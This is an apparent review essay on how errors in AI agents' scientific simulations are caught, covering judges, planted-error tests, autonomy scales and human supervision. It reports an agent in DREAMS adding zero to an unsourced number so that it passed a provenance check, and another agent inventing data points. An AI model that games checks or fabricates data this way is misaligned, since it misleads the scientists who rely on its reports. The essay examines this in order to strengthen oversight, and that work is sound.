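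Some errors can't be found before the calculation runs. Nobody knows in advance how fine a k-point mesh a new material needs, so LatticeMind leaves convergence tests to the DFT program. LatticeMind also can't tell whether the functional suits the material. The benchmark's reference values came from the literature or the Materials Project, a database of mostly calculated properties. If the agent and the database both use the PBE functional, the benchmark can count a band gap as correct even when it is far below the measured value.

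### Correct solutions of the wrong equations

Yang's system also had a model error that its checks could not detect. It simulated the spread of COVID-19 in eight American counties with a standard epidemic model and predicted when cases would peak. The predictions for six of the counties missed the target of at most 10% error, and the audit flagged none of them. The average error across all eight was 12.4%, and the largest was 22%.

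Nothing was wrong with the numerical solution. The audit had checked that the population stayed constant, that no group became negative and that cumulative deaths never fell, but a bad epidemic model can pass all three checks. This model could not represent when governments had imposed restrictions, and only a comparison with reported case numbers revealed the problem. An expert's model that included the timing of restrictions reduced the average error to 8.9%. Yang attributes the error to the choice of model, not the numerical method, and does not count these eight results among the 134 cases used to calculate the 1.5%.

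The same thing happened on a smaller scale when five more scientists posed problems. All five answers came with an error bound, but the chemical engineer among them rated one only partly correct. The agent had used a general formula for how fast a substance moves between the fluid and the solid in a reactor, instead of simulating the thin layer where this happens. Its values matched the expert's only to within 20%. The bound limits only the numerical error in solving the chosen equations, so it can't be used to judge whether those equations are good enough.

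A checker can catch some wrong equations. The Plan Agent wrote incorrect equations for four of 20 vague or incomplete requests, and the Judge caught all four because the units did not match or a parameter was physically impossible. This is a very small sample, and a checker that missed half of such errors would still catch four in a row about 6% of the time.

Errors that leave the units correct are harder to find. In the graphene simulation, the missing factor for bare copper is a pure number, so the units match with or without it. A conservation test would also miss the error if the simulation removed from the gas all the carbon it deposited. Catching it requires knowing that growth must stop once graphene covers the foil.

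A checker has no such rule to apply for carbon monoxide on platinum. A PBE calculation can be well-posed, fully converged and correctly linked from stage to stage, and still place the molecule at the hollow site. Only measurements and more accurate methods reveal this error.

### How many accepted results are faulty

Even when a checker can detect the relevant kind of fault, its catch rate does not tell users how far they can trust the results it accepts. In this invented example, an agent produces 1,000 results, of which 200 are faulty. A judge catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The last column shows what happens if half the results are faulty:

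| | 200 faulty | 500 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results accepted | 40 | 100 |
| Sound results accepted | 720 | 450 |
| All accepted results | 760 | 550 |
| Faulty share of accepted results | 5% | 18% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but an accepted result is more than three times as likely to be faulty in the second. In general,

faulty : sound after the judge = (faulty : sound before) × (share of faults missed) / (share of sound results accepted)

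With this judge, the last factor is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. The ratio of faulty to sound results falls from 1:4 to 1:18 in the first case, and from 1:1 to 1:4.5 in the second. So a judge that works well on routine problems can be much less useful on hard ones, even if it catches the same share of faulty results, because the agent makes more mistakes on hard problems.

If the agent and the judge share misconceptions, the judge's catch rate will probably fall as the agent improves. Suppose that 150 of the 200 faults are slips, all of which the judge catches. The other 50 come from shared misconceptions, and the judge catches only 10 of them, so it catches 160 of the 200 faults, or 80%. Now suppose a better agent makes no slips. Only 50 of its 1,000 results are faulty, but the judge still accepts 40 of them, along with 855 sound ones. The faulty share of the accepted results is 4.5%, barely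 lower than before, even though the agent makes only a quarter as many errors.

A second judge may not help either if it misses the same faults as the first. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it accepts only 8 of the 40 remaining faulty results and 648 of the 720 sound ones, which reduces the faulty share from 5.3% to 1.2%. But if it misses the same 40 faults and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound results, the share rises slightly, to 5.8%. This matters for DREAMS, where the judges come from the same developer as the agent they check.

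### Testing a checker with planted errors

To use this arithmetic, a researcher needs to know how many faults a checker misses and how many sound results it rejects. One way to find out is to plant errors, as the DREAMS researchers did with their 83 defective scenarios. Abram proposes taking a published paper, treating it as correct, and inserting a mistake before the checker reviews it. The mistake can be simple, such as a flipped sign, or subtle, such as a changed assumption that another agent carries through the rest of the paper.

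There are four possible outcomes:

| What the checker does | Correct? | Can a program score it reliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the planted error | Yes | Yes |
| Finds a real error in the original paper | Yes | No |
| Objects to a correct step | No | No |
| Misses the planted error | No | Yes |

A program that is given only the planted error can't distinguish between the middle two rows. It will count the discovery of a real error that wasn't planted as a false alarm, and so penalise the most careful checkers. An expert has to examine these objections, so the method takes more work than it first appears.

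Asking a checker to find the error in a paper reveals that there is one, so the checker can keep looking until something seems suspicious. Abram thinks asking whether the paper is correct is a more realistic and much harder test. That test must also include unaltered papers, because otherwise a checker that flags every paper would get a perfect score.

Crude errors make the test too easy because a checker can often find one, such as a flipped sign, by redoing the algebra without understanding the physics. Abram recommends mistakes that are mathematically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside the conditions where it holds. Someone must then confirm that each one is a mistake and not an acceptable alternative.

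The result also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble those that agents actually make. The judge in the invented example catches every slip but accepts four out of five results that contain a shared misconception, so a researcher who planted only slips would not discover that weakness.

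## What human scientists still have to check

People have to find the errors that both the agent and its checker miss. The difficulty depends on how much of the study the agent did alone, and agents are taking on larger pieces of work each year.

### From single calculations to whole studies

*Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) surveys 61 agent systems that set up, run and interpret simulations of atoms and molecules. Four appeared in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 in 2026 up to 8 August. They include DREAMS, and also MDCrow and ChemGraph, which did worse on the platinum problem.

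Dral and colleagues sorted the systems by the largest piece of work each had demonstrated. Twenty-seven perform only single calculations, such as finding the lowest-energy shape of a molecule. Twenty-nine plan and run a series of calculations and analyse the results, and four go from a question to a written paper. The scope of the remaining one is unclear. No system has yet run a research campaign, in which linked studies lead to several papers. ChemMate comes closest, having taken five separate studies from an idea to a written result, with a person approving the key steps.

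Agents become less reliable as they get more freedom. Aitomia, the group's 2025 system, succeeded in 99.6% of single calculations that left it few decisions. On tasks that demanded more autonomy, its success rate dropped to 70.9% and 45.6%.

Task length alone hardly explains such a steep fall, although longer tasks do fail more often because more can go wrong. If each step independently succeeds 99.6% of the time, the probability that all n steps succeed is 0.996ⁿ. This falls to 70.9% after 86 steps and to 45.6% after 196. Unless the tasks were that long, most of the extra failures probably came from decisions the agent now had to make itself, such as which calculations the question required.

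Dral and colleagues disclose a commercial interest. Dral co-founded and part-owns Aitomistic, which develops Aitomia's successor, Protomia. Protomia, which has not yet been systematically evaluated, was also one of the AI systems that built the survey's database and drafted its text. I don't expect this interest to have distorted the Aitomia figures, which are not flattering. It matters more for the survey's general claim that agents are becoming "more capable and trustworthy" partly because they can check their own work. That claim fits poorly with the evidence from graphene, dark-matter halos and gene networks.

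Outsiders will find it hard to test such claims. Most of the 61 systems come without software tests, several don't run as published, and only five can be tried online without installing anything. Dral and colleagues recorded what the papers reported and did not run the systems themselves.

### What each level of automation removes

Wang and colleagues classify agents by who is responsible for each of five stages of a study. Someone has to pose the question, define the design space (the candidates and variables to explore), choose a search strategy, run the calculations and deal with exceptions, meaning failures along the way. Their scale has six levels, which in outline look like this:

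| Level | What the machine does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Everything |
| L1 | Runs a fixed workflow, with scripted responses to routine errors | The question, the design space, the search, and any failure the script did not foresee |
| L2 | Runs the calculations and shares in the search and the handling of failures | The question, the design space, and whatever the agent can't resolve |
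| L3 | Searches a defined design space and handles all failures | The question and the design space |
| L4 | Also defines the design space | The question |
| L5 | Also poses the question | Nothing |

Wang and colleagues place conventional workflow software at L1 and DREAMS at an enhanced L2, approaching L3.

None of the five stages is a check on whether the result is right. Exception handling comes closest, but it covers failures during a run, and a PBE calculation that converges but wrongly puts carbon monoxide in the hollow site raises no exception. Wang and colleagues point out that an expert who does the work also checks settings and questions odd numbers along the way, and that a system that removes the expert has to replace this scrutiny.

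A reader can tell from a higher level which judgments people have stopped making, but not whether anything has taken over the checking. In a search for the cause of a wrong band gap, for example, the design space is the list of possible causes. A scientist who writes that list may notice that it lacks a plausible cause. At L4 the machine writes the list, so the scientist loses that chance to notice an omission.

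A person might notice a problem that a rule misses. During the development of DREAMS, an agent trying to use a number with no valid source added zero to it with the arithmetic tool, which gave the result a valid entry in the provenance record. Anyone reading that entry would wonder why the agent had added zero. Wang and colleagues now apply extra checks to arithmetic, but they could write them only after somebody had spotted the trick.

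### Grading the work instead of the answer

Dral and colleagues want separate grades for whether an agent chose a valid procedure, whether it carried out the computation correctly, and whether its conclusions follow from what it computed.

On the platinum problem, the unchecked version of DREAMS would get full marks for its final answer but fail on execution, because a fifth of its essential steps had gone wrong. The checked version would pass on execution, but its other two grades depend on what it claims. The calculation supports the claim that PBE favours the hollow site, but not that carbon monoxide actually sits there, because PBE is not a valid way to settle that question. The grader has to know this already, because it can't be learned from the files.

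In *El Agente Quntur*, Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026) had experts grade the calculation files of Quntur, an agent system for quantum chemistry developed mainly at the University of Toronto and first released in February 2026. Quntur ran 17 tasks five times each, and the experts graded four stages of every run: the plan, the shape of the molecule, the input files and their execution, and the analysis. The group chose human graders because many of the tasks have several valid solutions, and an automatic answer key would penalise some of them.

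For comparison, Claude Code attempted the same tasks with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same chemistry program. Quntur scored 90.5 out of 100 on average, and Claude Code scored 61.7. Quntur also used about a quarter as many tokens.

The files show how Claude Code lost its points. One task concerned the rate at which excited formaldehyde gives off light. Formaldehyde is flat in its normal state but bends into a shallow pyramid when excited. In all five runs, Claude Code kept the excited molecule flat and skipped the vibration calculation needed to find the bent shape, so repeating the task did not help.

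In another task, Claude Code had to predict chemical shifts, which chemists measure by nuclear magnetic resonance. A shift is a difference:

chemical shift = shielding in a reference compound − shielding in the sample

In four of the five runs, Claude Code left out at least one of the reference calculations. The omission might not be obvious from a table of plausible-looking numbers, but a grader can see it by opening the folder.

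There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about the scores. Quntur's developers also wrote the benchmark, and the graders could probably tell from the files which system had produced them. No human chemists took the test, so the score of 90.5 can't be compared with an expert's. Still, others can inspect the specific failures on record, which is more than most agent benchmarks offer.

### Published studies as a standard test

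Dral and colleagues also propose a standard test in which agents reproduce computational studies published before agents existed. The agent would receive the question and a defined set of inputs, and evaluators would compare its work with the published protocol and results. A general coding agent without chemistry skills would attempt the same studies to show whether a specialised system adds anything.

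They argue that it doesn't matter if the language model saw the published answer in training, because the evaluators grade the calculation, not the answer. That is true only if the evaluators can tell why the agent chose its settings. Huang's agent, for instance, tuned its manganese telluride calculation to a published value that had probably not converged. An evaluator who assumed the published study was correct might have given that run a good grade. It would be safer to grade the convergence tests first, without knowing how close the final number came.

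Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for the expert graders. In one study that Dral and colleagues describe, an agent called AICC did the additional calculations that referees had requested for five papers in *Nature Communications*. Two language models then compared its reports with the original authors' calculations. One scored the agent's work higher than the authors' and the other scored it lower.

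### When an agent explains a mismatch

An explanation for a surprising result is harder to grade than a missing file, as three of Quntur's longer case studies show.

The first case concerned DMABN, a molecule that fluoresces in two ways because it has two kinds of excited state. Quntur found that its results contradicted the known behaviour. After a literature search, it attributed the discrepancy to simulating the molecule in the gas phase, whereas the known behaviour occurs in solution. Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues consider this explanation correct.

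In the second, Quntur compared how different chemical groups affect a reaction of a platinum compound, and found a trend that clearly differed from the published one. It attributed the difference to the methods, but here its developers disagree. They say different methods should still give the same trend, and that most of the structures Quntur calculated for the midpoint of the reaction were probably wrong.

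The two explanations sound alike because both involve a difference between the calculation and the earlier work. Someone who reads only the final reports has little chance of telling the good one from the bad one, but further calculations could test both. If the missing solvent is the cause for DMABN, adding a solvent to the simulation should restore the known behaviour. Repeating the platinum calculation with the published method should reproduce the published trend if method differences are the explanation.

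The third case concerned acetylacetone, which exists in two forms that convert into each other. Quntur had to calculate the balance between them in water using two given models of the water, and both results disagreed badly with experiment. When the users asked for a comparison with earlier studies, Quntur recommended a third model, reran the calculations and came within 1 kilocalorie per mole of the measured value.

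That sounds impressive, but the measured value was known before the third model was chosen, so this may be a better model or a lucky third attempt. The tolerance is also generous. The ratio of the two forms depends exponentially on their energy difference ΔG:

ratio = exp(−ΔG/RT)

At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole changes the predicted ratio of the two forms by a factor of exp(1/0.59), or about 5.4. A calculation that predicted equal amounts of both forms would pass even if the true ratio were five to one. A better test would be to try the third model on a related molecule without giving the agent the measured ratio.

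### How closely people should supervise

Dral and colleagues expect supervision to move gradually from the single calculation to the whole project, mainly because "nobody will read every result of a run that lasts for months." They want to test agents thoroughly beforehand so that people can rely on the individual calculations later.

Huang, who had agents recompute 111 papers, attributes the agents' errors more to the surrounding software than to the model. Quntur and Claude Code used the same language model but scored 29 points apart, which supports this view. If Huang is right, developers can move many of today's human checks into software without waiting for better models. But Quntur's software makes the agent compare its results with the literature, and the agent still explained away the platinum trend.

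Fa and Culjak want an attempt to disprove each claim before anyone accepts it. This step can be combined with either of the other positions, though it adds work to every study.

Dral and colleagues are probably right about where supervision is heading, because agents produce work faster than people can read it, but I am less sure that the change is good. Chiang and He found the missing factor in the graphene model by comparing the code with published formulas term by term, and Sharma found a silicon sulfide recorded as pure silicon by looking at individual entries. A supervisor who reads only project summaries no longer makes these detailed checks, which have found many of the errors so far.

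### Dividing the work in one study

The division of work below combines ideas from the sources, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The example is carbon monoxide on platinum, because its measured values are known.

**Before the run**, a person chooses the reference value and writes down its uncertainty. Here it is the measured adsorption energy at quarter coverage, 1.68 ± 0.12 electronvolts (eV). The person then sets the tolerance. If the errors in the measurement and the calculation are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is

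u = √(u_measured² + u_numerical²)

Suppose 0.12 eV is one standard deviation and the person accepts a numerical uncertainty of 0.02 eV. Then the combined uncertainty u is √(0.0144 + 0.0004), or about 0.12 eV, and a tolerance of two standard deviations is 0.24 eV. The numerical part adds almost nothing, so there is no point in refining this calculation to the last thousandth of an eV. The tolerance includes no allowance for model error, because the comparison is meant to detect that error.

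The person also withholds a second measurement from the agent, in this case the site where the molecule sits. Someone other than the agent should enter the measured values, because an agent invented data points when it read a figure for the tritium program TMAP8.

During the run, ordinary program code uses fixed rules to check convergence. It checks that a higher cutoff, a denser k-point mesh, a thicker slab and a wider vacuum gap each change the result by less than an agreed amount, and that all the calculations in a comparison use the same settings. The agent sees the reference value only after the code has locked the settings. A log counts every calculation, including abandoned ones. If a failure doesn't fit any rule, the agent stops and asks a scientist.

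Suppose that after the run the agent reports the same result as Grinberg and colleagues, the hollow site with an adsorption energy of 1.81 eV. The energy is within the tolerance, but the site contradicts the withheld measurement, so the result fails. Numerical error is small by this point, so the functional is the likely cause of the disagreement.

Withholding the correct site from the agent matters here. Grinberg and colleagues' value for the top site was 1.73 eV, which is even closer to the measured energy. An agent that knew the correct site could have reported only this number, and the reader would not have learned that its calculation predicted a different site.

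The person still has four things to inspect:

| What to inspect | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Raw output behind the final number | Unconverged runs, missing calculations, settings that differ from the report |
| Choice of functional or other model | Known failures for this kind of material or bond |
| Unexplained agreement | Errors that cancel: does the match survive when one setting gets finer? |
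| Unexplained disagreement | A test of the agent's explanation, not just the explanation |

People tend to skip the third row because a good match gives them no reason to look further. A real study would also need a less famous problem or an unpublished measurement.

### Too many calculations to read

A checked DREAMS run on the platinum problem made almost 2,000 calls to a language model, so nobody will read all of it. Reading a random sample usually catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent runs 200 calculations and four are faulty. A person who opens 20 at random has a 35% chance of finding at least one faulty calculation, and would have to open 105 to raise that chance to 95%. If 40 were faulty, opening 20 would almost certainly reveal at least one.

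Human scientists usually do better to start from the final claim and work backwards. For example, the energy difference between two sites on platinum comes from two total energies, so they can read both output files in full, then the convergence tests that justify their settings. A provenance record makes this quick. Working backwards misses the calculations that the agent ran and then left out, so they should open a few of those as well.

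Automatic checks save reading time but cost money. Full checking in DREAMS takes about 13 times as many input tokens. Quntur's study of DMABN cost about 25 US dollars in language-model fees, not counting the chemistry calculations. Dral and colleagues note that agents also increase the cost of those calculations, because they run more of them than a person would and often rerun failed ones with different settings. Dral and colleagues want developers to report both language-model and calculation costs, including those of failed attempts, but most of the papers they surveyed report neither.

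To save money, Dral's group uses a small local model for routine work and calls the strongest models only for critical steps. That is sensible as long as someone can tell in advance which steps are critical. Sharma's small model went wrong when copying numbers from papers, a step that looks routine.

It is also unclear how future scientists will learn to supervise agents. Dral and colleagues complain that agents miss flaws obvious only to experts with decades of experience. In their own course, new students turn to the agent by default for any calculation. The researchers propose teaching students to justify their choices of method, inspect raw output and trace each conclusion back to a calculation. This may work, but today's experts developed their judgment by doing the calculations themselves, and it is too early to know whether supervising an agent teaches the same judgment.

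### An error that chemists and AI both missed

Human reviewers can share an agent's blind spots even when they know the field well. The clearest recent example comes from laboratory work, not simulation. In October 2026, Google and the company Molecule.one searched for a new chemical reaction by combining Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's AI platform, which also directs a robotic laboratory. The resulting preprint is titled *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*.

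The most detailed news account is IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Within three days, the AI proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond, all in one container. On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Chemists reviewed and adjusted the plan, and two days later the robots started work.

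The experiments produced some promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen did not move. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, neither the people nor the AI had identified the problem beforehand.

Nearly all of the 384 planned experiments contained the same two ingredients, so they could nearly all fail for the same reason, and running more of them would not have helped. The human review wasn't an independent check on this point, because the chemists had overlooked the same thing as the AI. Mixing the two ingredients on their own first would probably have revealed the problem with very little effort, if anyone had thought to do it.

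One experiment did not use the incompatible pair, and it worked. The chemists ran their own tests, and the AI then planned a new round that replaced the faulty ingredient and changed other conditions. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in a final round, six of seven did.

The project recovered within weeks because the failure was impossible to miss, but a simulation can fail without any obvious sign. If an agent uses an unsuitable functional for 384 calculations, it gets 384 plausible numbers, and their consistency may look reassuring. It makes sense to list the choices that all the calculations in a large batch share, and to test each one on a case with a measured answer before running the batch.

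R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes an earlier Molecule.one project, with OpenAI, in which robots ran 10,080 reactions on tiny volumes to improve the yield of a reaction that medicinal chemists use. Chemists then checked the results by running the reaction by hand on a larger scale with 14 representative pairs of starting materials, and 11 gave higher yields than before. Fourteen pairs are a small sample, but the chemists used different equipment, so a fault in the robotic laboratory could not have produced the same improvement. The equivalent for a simulation would be to recalculate a few of the most important results with a different method.
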